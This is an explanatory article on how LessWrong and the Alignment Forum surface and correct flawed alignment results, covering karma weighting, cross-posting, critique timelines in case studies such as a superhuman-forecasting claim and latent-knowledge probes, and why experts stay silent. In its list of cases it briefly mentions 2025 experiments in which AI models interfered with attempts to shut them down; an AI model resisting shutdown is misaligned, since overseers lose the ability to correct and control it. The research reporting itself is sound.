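# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum correct flawed AI alignment results

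## What are these forums, and how can a reader object to a result there?

LessWrong is a public website for essays and discussion about human reasoning. It is also one of the main places where people publish research on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act in line with human values. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for researchers in that field, and the same team runs both. Authors can publish there without a referee, so readers have to notice and point out errors after publication, such as a gap in a proof or an experiment that measures something other than what its title describes.

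The team chose this arrangement deliberately. In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, it argued in 2021 that journals and conferences might have served best in the past, but that a well-designed forum was now a better way for the field to develop good standards, through immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality". Correction therefore depends on who may comment where and what a vote does.

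### The two sites and who may post

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and his writing drew many readers who cared about AI to the site. Staff welcome posts on practically any topic, according to LessWrong's FAQ (2019, updated since). Anyone can open an account, but a staff member reads a newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. Staff list rejected submissions, usually with a reason, on a public page introduced in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. LessWrong's policy on language-model writing bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text.

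The Alignment Forum is newer than LessWrong. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, and opened officially on 29 October 2018 after a beta in July, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

Far fewer people could post freely on the Alignment Forum. It had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. Doing alignment research professionally was not enough to qualify, and staff expected to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's work. An administrator wrote under the post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that staff accept almost no applications and do not answer them, but do look at them when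 they next send out invitations.

Everyone else can either post on LessWrong and hope that someone promotes the piece, or submit it to the Alignment Forum's review queue. Staff promise a decision within three days, and a rejection comes with at least one sentence of explanation. According to the notice to authors in the AI Alignment Forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the piece is already public on LessWrong during the review. Anyone with an account can comment on it there.

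### How posts and comments cross over

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database. Every Alignment Forum post and comment automatically appears on LessWrong, but only some LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum. Alignment Forum readers see only what its members wrote and what someone approved, so they have to go to LessWrong to read the whole conversation.

Suppose a graduate student who is not an Alignment Forum member finds a mistake in a member's proof and comments about it on LessWrong. Her comment appears under the post on LessWrong but not on the Alignment Forum, so the post looks unchallenged there. It will appear there if any member moves it, or automatically if a member replies to it from the Alignment Forum, and she can then take part in the discussion there. If she had tried to comment on the Alignment Forum itself, her comment would have gone into the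 three-day queue.

Whole posts can also move from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, including posts that criticise other posts. The 2021 rules let any member promote a post. Site staff have also described a stricter practice, in which a few moderators and trusted researchers move posts and other members can only suggest them. A highly upvoted 2020 post on learning algorithms apparently reached the Alignment Forum this way.

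Moderators can also remove content from the Alignment Forum. In one case, a moderator moved a critical comment about a debate between AI researchers so that it appeared only on LessWrong. The moderator accepted that an objection to someone's whole style of reasoning can be valid, but thought that raising one briefly comes across as sniping and that such disagreements need their own high-effort discussion. The commenter agreed, and had not meant to post on the Alignment Forum.

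### What a vote does

Every post and comment carries a score called karma. Staff ask users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which is not quite the same question as whether a claim is true. Users have karma as well, the sum of what their posts and comments have earned, and it sets the weight of their votes. One click casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, and its weight climbs much further with the voter's standing. These are some of the values from a table that jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, wrote with others:

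| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If twelve readers with 100 karma each give a new post an ordinary upvote, its score is 12, not counting any vote by its author. If a specialist with 10,000 karma then finds a serious error and casts a strong downvote, the score falls to 3. An ordinary downvote would have lowered it only to 10. If all twelve readers had instead held the button down to cast strong upvotes, the score would have been 36, and the specialist's strong downvote would have lowered it only to 27. A reader who hovers over the score can see that there were 13 votes, but not that one of the voters found an error.

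Staff forbid mass voting and voting from duplicate accounts. The software also limits how often heavily downvoted users, including critics, can post or comment.

In 2022 LessWrong added agreement votes to comments. A reader can now upvote a comment as worth reading and separately mark it as wrong. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma, and at launch they didn't affect the order of comments either. Their weight depends on the voter's standing, and soon after the launch one user noticed a comment that a single vote had taken to minus 10. Some users had wanted "true" and "false" buttons instead because they doubted that agreement tracks truth, while others saw little difference. The feature covered only comments, so posts had no agreement score.

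Alignment Forum karma is a second score that counts only votes by the forum's members. A member's vote on a cross-posted item changes both this score and the LessWrong score, while anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. LessWrong shows Alignment Forum karma next to an omega symbol. The Alignment Forum shows only Alignment Forum karma, so downvotes from non-members don't change what its readers see.

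### Which posts and comments readers see

A moderator classifies each new LessWrong post as either Frontpage or Personal blogpost. Frontpage posts are broadly relevant to the site's interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. All other posts are Personal blogposts, which don't appear in the main list unless a reader ticks a box to include them. Moderators apply the same criteria to posts that rebut a recent result.

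The "Latest" list ranks posts with a formula from the technology site Hacker News, in which karma raises a post and age lowers it. Users can also make whole topics rank higher or lower. The default settings favour posts on rationality and "world modeling". Staff introduced this boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out the rest.

Since June 2024, LessWrong's front page has by default shown logged-in users a mixture of posts, half from Latest and half from a recommendation engine that chooses for each reader from more than ten years of posts (*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*). Early versions of the engine raised click rates by 20 to 30 percent, mostly by recommending clickbait. The team responded by requiring that 50 percent of recommendations be more than a year old, 30 percent between 30 days and a year old, and 20 percent newer. An old result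 can therefore reach new readers long after the argument about it has died down.

LessWrong has usually sorted comments by score, with the highest first. One user complained to staff that early comments keep collecting votes at the top while late ones go unread. Staff have considered an order that ranks recent comments higher, and one of them thought the change had already happened. On the oldest posts, which predate threaded replies, comments run from oldest to newest, so a later note that a finding failed to replicate appears at the bottom. The home page used to have a section listing the latest comments by time. The team has replaced it with an algorithmic feed, though the FAQ still describes the old section.

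Moderators curate about three Frontpage posts a week, choosing ones they find especially well written, insightful or otherwise important. These posts get a star and go out by email to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of the subscribers open the email.

### Ways to object

The simplest way for a reader to object is to comment under the post. The author can get a notification, and other readers can vote on the comment or reply to it.

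A reader who wants to say less can use a reaction. A developer explained in *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts* that the reader points at some text in a comment, clicks the button that appears beside it, and picks a symbol, which stays attached to those words. LessWrong's symbols include "Weak Argument", "Why? / Citation?" and "Misunderstands position?", as well as probabilities from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. The commenter learns which words a reader doubts, but little about why. Early users argued over labels such as "I already addressed this". One found it rude to answer a long paragraph with a single click, and another replied that people sometimes need a way to leave an unproductive thread.

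A reader can also question someone else's result in a quick take, which is a short, informal post. Raemon (2017) set up *Raemon's Shortform*, an early page of such posts, for ideas that did not feel ready for a full post. A quick take appears on its writer's own page and in a general listing, not under the work it criticises.

A critic with a longer argument, including data or a derivation, can write a reply post. The reply has its own karma and can appear on the front page or be curated separately from the original. Someone reading the original will find the reply only by following a link from the comments or from the list of later posts that mention it. If the critic is not an Alignment Forum member, the reply first appears only on LessWrong, even when the original is on both sites.

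Any user can send the author a private message. These exchanges aren't public, so a count of visible objections will always miss some. Users can also object much later, in LessWrong's annual review, which invites them to review the previous year's posts and vote on them.

### What the author can do

An author who accepts an objection can say so in a reply or use the "Changed My Mind" or "Oops!" reaction. Neither changes the post itself, so a reader who skips the comments will not know about the objection or that the author accepted it.

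Authors can also edit the post. The LessWrong editor saves earlier revisions, but a new reader sees the current text and cannot tell from it that a claim used to be stronger, so many authors add a note at the top. LessWrong's staff do this in their policy on AI-written text, which opens with an update that directs readers to a newer version and names the one section that still holds. The newer version is a successor post, meaning a new post that replaces or revises an old one. Without the note, a reader who reached the old page from a search engine would have no reason to look for the newer one.

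The most drastic step is to return the post to draft, which leaves it visible only to its author, the people the author shares it with, and moderators. In very rare cases, moderators do this themselves.

Some authors can also moderate the comments on their own posts, including objections. They need more than 50 karma to do this on Personal blogposts and more than 2,000 to do it on Frontpage posts too. They must first declare a moderation style, which ranges from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror". They can then delete a comment or a whole thread, and ban a user from commenting on one of their posts or on all of them. The writer of a deleted comment gets a copy by private message and could still publish it elsewhere on the site.

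### Four kinds of flaw

What would count as a correction depends on what is wrong with the result.

An invalid proof has a step that does not follow. For example, a proof that a certain kind of AI agent always accepts being switched off might divide by a quantity that can be zero. A critic only has to identify that step, and the author then has to repair it, weaken the theorem or give the theorem up.

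In a confounded experiment, something other than the proposed cause could have produced the result. Say a model tells fewer lies after "honesty training", but the training also made its answers much shorter, which left less room for lies. Pointing this out puts the claim in doubt but does not prove it wrong. To settle the question, somebody usually has to rerun the experiment with answers of equal length.

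An author can overinterpret sound data. For example, they might find that a small network plans two moves ahead in a toy maze and conclude that language models have long-term goals. Changing the title and a few sentences may be enough to correct the post, though the author and critic can disagree for a long time about which sentences to change.

Old evidence presented as new is harder to spot from the post alone. A post might present a chatbot's flattery of its users as a new warning sign when earlier papers had already measured the same behaviour in similar models. Every number in the post may be right, so the critic has to know the earlier papers to spot the problem. The critic can then cite them and explain that readers who had already taken them into account have little reason to change their minds again.

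## How soon does a sound critique appear?

A correction happens in three steps: someone publishes an objection that holds up, the author accepts it at least in part, and the post changes. Correction lag is the time from the post's publication to any one of these steps. A post can receive a sound objection within two days and still be unchanged years later.

An objection counts as sound if it identifies a real fault in the argument or the evidence, even if the conclusion could still be true. People often agree only in hindsight that an objection was sound, so the date of the first sound objection is less certain than the date of publication.

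The lag before a sound critique appeared varied enormously across eight cases. They include a 2020 post about a neural network that seemed to have developed its own learning algorithm, and a 2025 theorem about natural latents, which are summaries of the world that different minds should be able to share. They also include the 2025 experiments in which AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The other four concern AI forecasting, hidden knowledge in language models and the theory of rational choice. A dash marks a step with no established date.

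| Case | Published | First sound objection | Author's acknowledgement | Change to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply post on AI forecasting | 12 September 2024 | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Superhuman AI forecasting | 8 September 2024 | By 10 September 2024 | None; an author defended the claim | None on the original page by mid-2026 |
| Shutdown experiments | July 2025 | Same month | – | – |
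| Learning-algorithms post | August 2020 | 7.5 days later | Author replied with questions | – |
| Natural-latents theorem | 2025 | About eight weeks later | Conceded | – |
| AI 2027 timelines model | 3 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | In part, by 19 June 2025 | Promised by 19 June 2025 |
| Discovering Latent Knowledge | December 2022 | March 2023 | – | – |
| Coherence theorems | Many essays, from about 2008 | In part in 2019, in full in February 2023 | No single author | No single post |

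### The claim of superhuman forecasting

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, announced a bot that it described as superhuman at predicting world events. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot works. A user enters a question, such as whether a candidate will win an election. The bot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes search queries, collects news articles, lists reasons for and against, and estimates a probability. The team also posted a version of the announcement on LessWrong, titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*.

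The team tested the bot by asking it about past events while hiding the outcomes, a method called retrodiction. It used 177 questions from Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same events. The bot's accuracy was 87.7 percent, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0 percent. Crowds usually beat individual forecasters, so the team reasoned that a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman. But the test only works if GPT-4o did not learn the outcomes in training and the search does not turn up articles written or updated afterwards.

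Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tested the search engine's date filter, which the team had relied on. One of the team's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, so Habryka searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The first result had a 2022 date but included updates from April 2024. Habryka also read the bot's source code and thought it would let such an article through. He was partly wrong, as he found when he looked again after a comment on Manifold, a prediction market site. The code did check when a page was last updated, though he doubted that web pages report this reliably. Another commenter pointed out that even an old article that was never updated can reveal the answer, because search engines rank an article higher once events have proved it right.

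Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier forecasting paper, reran the bot on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. Halawi compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot was about halfway between the crowd and that 50 percent baseline. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's forecasting newsletter *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), commenters found that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023.

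Halawi published these results in a thread on X a few minutes after midnight UTC on 10 September, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. The first sound objection therefore took about two days at most. One LessWrong commenter found the rerun's results so bad that they wanted somebody else to repeat the rerun before they trusted it. Metaculus's later survey of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), still described Halawi's check as informal, but counted the original result among those that fail on other questions.

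A longer critique followed on 12 September, when nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* on LessWrong. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, and they disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of their work obsolete. They pointed out a problem that could be found without running any code: the bot beat the crowd only after its team applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's. Metaculus gives the bot's Brier score as 0.0999 before the correction and 0.0934 after, against 0.0952 for the crowd.

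The reply post also contained a mistake. It said that the team had compared the bot with the average of five randomly chosen human forecasters. A reader questioned this in the comments, and FutureSearch agreed that it was wrong, deleted the claim and added a dated note, all on the day of publication. The mistake was easy to fix because the rest of the argument did not depend on it. On 16 September, FutureSearch also clarified a sentence about a different paper.

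The original authors were slower to respond. One commenter was annoyed that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director and a co-author, had left up a thread on X with 450,000 views after people raised doubts. Another replied that nobody should have to change their mind within a day. They suggested one to two weeks for a first response, depending on how long the concerns take to investigate, and thought peer review rarely works as well or as quickly. A third objected that under peer review the public would never have seen the claim.

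Hendrycks defended the claim. In mid-2026 the Center's page still had "superhuman" in its title and text, with no correction note. The LessWrong version is milder, introducing only "an AI forecasting bot", but nothing on it shows whether or when anyone toned it down.

A description of the general problem also took longer to appear. About nine months after the claim, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used examples from earlier papers to describe many ways later information can leak into such tests. None of this settles how good newer systems are. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would catch up with the very best human forecasters in about six months.

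### The search for hidden knowledge

The critique took longer to develop in the second case, and three groups contributed to it. In December 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which they tried to find out what a language model internally represents as true, even when its written answers are false. Burns explained in a LessWrong post that month why this could matter for alignment.

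Their method starts with a yes-or-no question and makes two statements from it, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The researchers feed both to the model and record its internal activity. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity and gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Training only makes this quantity as small as possible:

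(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percent more accurate than the models' own answers.

In March 2023, about three months after the paper, Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* on LessWrong. In further experiments with the method, Roger found more than 20 probes with similar accuracy for most of the question sets, each using a completely different direction in the model's activity. On some easy sets, even random probes averaged about 75 percent accuracy. The original numbers could therefore be correct even if the method had not found one special place where the model stores its knowledge. In mid-2023,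 Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes failed to generalise in very basic ways.

The most general objection came in December 2023, a year after the paper. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can score perfectly on the formula by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, instead of truth. If h is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it does not, the probe can answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero, so the probe gets a perfect score.

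The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each text, and the probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of the answer to the question.

The lag depends on the objection. Burns's own post already discussed whether a probe might pick up what a human would say instead of what the model believes. Roger's measurements appeared after three months, and the two-line proof after a year.

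### The missing coherence theorems

In the third case, it is hard even to date the original claim. From about 2008, writers on AI risk argued that a sufficiently capable AI would maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by how likely the outcome is, and takes the action with the highest total. These writers claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any other kind of agent will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2019, is a well-known version of the argument.

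In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied with *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, which goes through the theorems that people usually cite and argues that none of them has this conclusion. The most famous one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not prove that an agent who breaks one of the axioms will lose out.

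One of these axioms, completeness, requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between holidays in Rome and Oslo might be unable to rank them. Adding a 10 euro fee to the Rome trip does not help her decide, although she would rather go to Rome without the fee. (If she were exactly indifferent, the fee would make her prefer Oslo.) She might swap Rome for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome with the fee, and end up 10 euros worse off. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

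She can protect herself by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up Rome without the fee, so she refuses Rome with the fee. Her preferences are still incomplete, but the trick no longer works on her.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* had already made part of this argument on LessWrong in 2019, describing how an agent could have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. A few months after Thornley's post, Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that such agents would often have reason to make commitments that gradually complete their preferences. But their reply is about how capable agents will behave, whereas a reader can check what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states in any textbook. Thornley's post came nearly four years after Yudkowsky's LessWrong post and about fifteen years after the earliest versions of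 the claim.

### Does it matter how hard a claim is to check?

The time before a sound critique appeared varied widely, even among claims that critics could check in the same way. The cases therefore don't follow the order one would expect, with critiques that need only reading coming first, those that need code next, and those that involve proofs last. Reading and some knowledge of the field were enough to critique both the learning-algorithms post and the coherence claim, but the first critique took 7.5 days and the second took years. Critics ran code or queries against the forecasting bot within two days, while Roger's experiments on latent knowledge took three months. The error in the natural-latents proof surfaced after about eight weeks, and the two-line proof about latent knowledge took longer to appear.

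A sound critique takes at least as long as the check behind it. Halawi could rerun the forecasting bot so soon because its authors had released the code and anyone could try the bot for free. Beyond that, much of the delay seems to depend on when a capable person decides to look.

FutureSearch's reply post offers a better comparison, because the same critics examined four forecasting papers at once. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had first posted one of them in February 2024. They concluded from 31 questions that a group of language models was about as accurate as a human crowd. They treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd had scored 0.19, so simple subtraction shows that a forecaster who said 50 percent every time, and scored 0.25, would have counted as its equal.

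FutureSearch considered Halawi's own paper, from 28 February 2024, by far the best of the four. But its abstract described the system as nearing the crowd's accuracy, although the gap in Brier scores was 0.03 and the paper treated 0.02 as a large margin. FutureSearch raised these points more than six months after both papers appeared. Other people may have published the same objections elsewhere sooner, so that delay is an upper limit. Still, the objections to these papers were no harder to find than the ones to the Center's bot. The Center had made a bolder claim, and its thread on X had more than half a million views within two days.

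Attention on LessWrong itself fades quickly. The Hacker News formula, on which LessWrong based its list of latest posts, is usually given as points / (age in hours + 2)^1.8. With that exponent, a week-old post needs about 29 times as many points as a day-old post to rank equally. A site can choose a smaller exponent, but even with an exponent of 1, the older post would need between six and seven times as many.

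Many users are also away while a post is new. *Data Analysis of LW*, written by a LessWrong team member around 2019, found that the median user visited the site on only two or three days a month. If those days fell at random, that user would have a roughly even chance of visiting during a post's first week.

The critics of the natural-latents theorem, the AI 2027 model and the latent-knowledge paper all published long after that first week. A post can therefore still draw a critique after it leaves the front page, although fewer people will probably notice an error by chance. Outsiders cannot measure this effect because only LessWrong's administrators can see a post's view count. The team decided against showing the counts because it feared that authors would start writing for clicks.

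### The flaws that nobody has found

The eight cases include only flaws that somebody eventually found. Unnoticed errors have no lag to record, and leaving them out makes the forums look faster than they are.

Suppose 100 posts from the same month each contain one serious error. Readers find 40 of the errors within a week and another 20 over the following year, and never find the other 40. Someone who collects the known cases at the end of the year will have 60, and will conclude that two thirds of errors come to light within a week, when the true figure is 40 percent. Waiting longer would not fix this, because the collector does not know which of the remaining posts are wrong.

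Recent posts also tilt the list towards quick corrections, because an error in a post from last month can only have a lag of a month or less. Famous cases add another bias, since a claim with half a million views has far more potential critics than an ordinary post with a few hundred. The eight cases show that a sound critique can arrive within days or after many years, but not how long it usually takes.

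No known study has systematically measured how long corrections take to appear on either forum. The LessWrong team's analysis counted posts, comments, votes and views, but did not try to identify objections. Researchers could easily calculate the time to the first comment from public timestamps, but someone with the right expertise would still have to judge which comments were sound.

A better study would start with a random sample of old posts instead of known mistakes. Experts would look for errors without seeing the comments, then check whether and when a reader had pointed each one out. If two experts worked separately, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of how many errors both had missed. If one found ten errors, the other found eight, and four were the same, the standard estimate would be 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 errors in total. Together they would have found 14,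 so they would have missed about six. The real number would probably be higher, because both experts would tend to catch the same obvious mistakes.

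## Who writes critiques, and why do readers who see a flaw stay silent?

Nobody has to check the results posted on the forums or write about their flaws. Critics usually work unpaid, and most of the benefit goes to other readers.

Reviewing a paper can take a whole day. One volunteer who reviewed a paper on probes said the review took about eight hours, half of it spent rereading the paper and catching up on earlier research.

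Arguing in public is also slower than talking in private. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 LessWrong post, describes a retreat where the vast majority of the alignment researchers there took little or no part in either forum. The writer hadn't asked them why, but guessed that the reasons included downvotes, harsh replies and a public record of being wrong.

Researchers who answered in the comments gave more specific reasons. Rohin Shah had moved one technical argument to private messages, and estimated that the two sides understood each other about five times faster that way, because replies came at once and each person had to justify only the points on which they disagreed. Shah later published a summary, but most such exchanges stay private, so nobody else can spot a mistake that both sides have made. Another commenter worried about writing hasty comments, because a mistake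 that people would forgive in conversation stays online under its author's name.

A critic who finds a flaw can earn karma and public credit. A critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, by a physicist who writes as titotal, soon had 273 karma on LessWrong and 213 on the EA Forum. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the natural-latents theorem was wrong, and David Lorell credited them in the opening lines of the follow-up post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

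Someone who spends the same eight hours and finds no error has much less to show for it. Few people write a post to say that a result held up, so readers can't tell whether anyone has carefully checked an unchallenged post.

### Why experts stay silent

A few people who could have objected have explained why they didn't. The fullest record of their reasons is in the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an August 2020 post on learning algorithms. In those comments, Shah objected that basic theory already predicted the behaviour readers were treating as important new evidence.

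Shah saw the post when it first appeared, guessed what was wrong with it, and decided not to click the link. He commented only after it had collected many votes, moderators had curated it, and another post had drawn on it. He was disappointed that he had to be the one to do it. Evan Hubinger, who had upvoted the post to encourage engagement with academic research, had already discussed the problem privately with a colleague. He felt that a comment would only repeat a paper he had co-written, and that he didn't have time to keep repeating himself. Shah called these reasons sensible but disliked the incentives behind them.

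Newcomers have more to fear from posting a critique. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. A mathematics graduate student privately wrote down disagreements with it, and shared them only after Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had made many of the same points in a rebuttal. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept them private. The main reason was the effort of turning notes into a proper post. The second was fear of looking like a self-important beginner while trying to start a career in the field. The student had also expected, correctly, that someone better known would write a better reply.

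If every reader expects somebody else to object, nobody may do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N readers see a flaw. Each gains b if anyone points it out, and pays c to do it personally. If they choose independently, with the same odds of speaking up, and none of them could do better by changing those odds, the chance that everyone stays silent is:

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

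When the effort of commenting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody comments is 4 percent with two readers and about 17 percent with ten. A larger audience can therefore make silence more likely. Real readers can wait to see whether someone else comments first, and the formula does not account for this, but waiting delays the correction.

Some experts give feedback privately. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, complained in a quick take that the incentives pushed him to publish on the Alignment Forum as late as possible, because once a piece was public, it felt wrong to send it to researchers who read the forum anyway. Private feedback can remove errors before anyone else sees them, but outsiders don't learn which objections the author heard and rejected.

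Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said that much of the argument over AI 2027 had also taken place in private before titotal's critique appeared. At first titotal was happy to wait for the forecast to fail, but decided to write the critique as the forecast kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Shah and titotal both went public because a claim had become influential. Experts have much less reason to critique a flawed post with few readers, even if one of those readers is about to build on it.

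### Paying and assigning critics

Error bounties, which are payments for finding mistakes, have been small. In a notice that bwr posted on the EA Forum, Palisade Research, which ran the 2025 shutdown experiments, offered money for evidence about its own beliefs. It set two prizes of $20 on each of 21 points, plus between 4 and 20 bonuses of $50 for especially strong evidence. The payments would total between $1,040 and $1,840, with a limit of $500 per person. The AI 2027 team has also paid a bounty.

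Even a $50 bonus works out to $6.25 an hour for an eight-hour review. That might persuade a reader to share a paper they already know, but probably not to rerun an experiment. Prizes may also erode the field's habit of cooperating and sharing ideas freely, as one researcher feared in a comment on *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*.

Organisers can make particular people responsible for a review instead of waiting for volunteers. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried this themselves to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. They began by asking authors which posts they wanted reviewed. One reader thought reviewers should always get the author's permission, because a public review can be painful and might put people off writing.

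Finding enough qualified reviewers is harder. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* asked who the reviewers would be, how much time they would spend and what they would get in return. The commenter doubted that LessWrong's usual volunteers would review well, since forum comments seldom dealt with technical details and many commenters seemed to know too little about machine learning to judge them.

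Research groups can solve this problem by making the check a separate project, as FutureSearch did with the forecasting papers and Google DeepMind researchers did with the latent-knowledge method. Their employers pay for the hours, and the critique counts as research. But groups pick targets that matter to their own work, such as a rival's claim in the case of a company that builds forecasting bots. Few organisations have any reason to spend a week checking an independent researcher's theorem.

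### Rate limits

Willing critics may also be limited in how often they can comment. In 2023 LessWrong introduced automatic rate limits. Users with less than 5 karma could write at most three comments a day, and users with negative karma only one. Other limits depended on the votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments.

The team required several different downvoters for the stricter limits so that one angry reader could not restrict a critic. This didn't always work, because people who comment a lot usually collect a few downvoters even if most readers like what they write, and a single strong downvote from an opponent could then push them over the threshold. One user complained of this, and also believed that readers had downvoted a correct technical claim out of ignorance.

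Raymond Arnold, the moderator known as Raemon, agreed that the system probably shouldn't have limited this user. But Arnold saw no simple way to protect technical critics, because confused people also write comments that look technical, and too many such comments drive away people doing real work. The team later restricted the escalating limits to users whose total karma was negative.

### The ban on Said Achmiz

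The longest argument about critics on LessWrong concerns Said Achmiz, who had spent many years asking authors for definitions, examples and evidence, and telling them when he found their answers inadequate. In 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and another user, Duncan Sabien, the moderators limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold wrote in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* that the team had by then spent hundreds of hours on how to moderate the two of them. Habryka had suggested offering Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less.

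In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka acknowledged that few people had done as much to shape the site's culture, and that Achmiz's comments helped keep it from becoming a place where everyone praises everyone else. But Habryka worried more that the site would fill with sneering and people would stop offering new ideas.

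Habryka's argument starts with the effort of replying. He guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so an author would need five hours to answer six comments that a critic wrote in one hour. The critic can leave at any point, but an author who stops replying may seem to have no answer. Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who ignores simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant".

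Habryka also suspected that votes made these exchanges worse. He thought that a few replies into a thread, most of the remaining voters were moderators or a handful of very active users whose votes carried extra weight. An author could easily mistake their judgment for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka had not looked at the voting data and was not confident about this.

Zack Davis, a LessWrong author and friend of Achmiz, argued in his May 2026 reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, that a forum can only make people get their arguments right if commenters point out every error they see, including those that don't affect the main conclusion. He said that asking takes less work than answering because checking is often easier than producing, so a persistent critic does unpaid work for the author. Readers can downvote a bad question, he wrote, and the author can ignore it. Davis added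 that Achmiz had explained his 2020 remark the day he made it, saying that the author did not have to reply personally as long as the question was answered somewhere.

An author loses little by ignoring bad questions if readers can tell them from good ones. Otherwise, the author has to answer the bad questions too or lose credibility.

The two also disagree about whether Achmiz drove authors away. Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason they didn't want to post or comment. In an earlier discussion, he had listed Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among those Achmiz discouraged. When Davis asked Alexander, he said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka answered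 that Achmiz had come up in conversations with both men years before. Davis asked Alexander again, and Alexander said he could not remember this but trusted Habryka's account.

Davis found five authors who had complained publicly. Only Sabien, who had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz, clearly fitted Habryka's stronger claim. Habryka said he would have made the same decision even if no prominent authors had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself.

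Eight users had already barred Achmiz from commenting on their posts, and Davis considered this a sufficient remedy. Habryka disagreed because Achmiz had then criticised authors elsewhere on the site for using that power. Davis found those comments reasonable. Barring a critic in the middle of an argument may also mislead readers into thinking he has run out of arguments. Achmiz had used his own page to explain that he could no longer reply.

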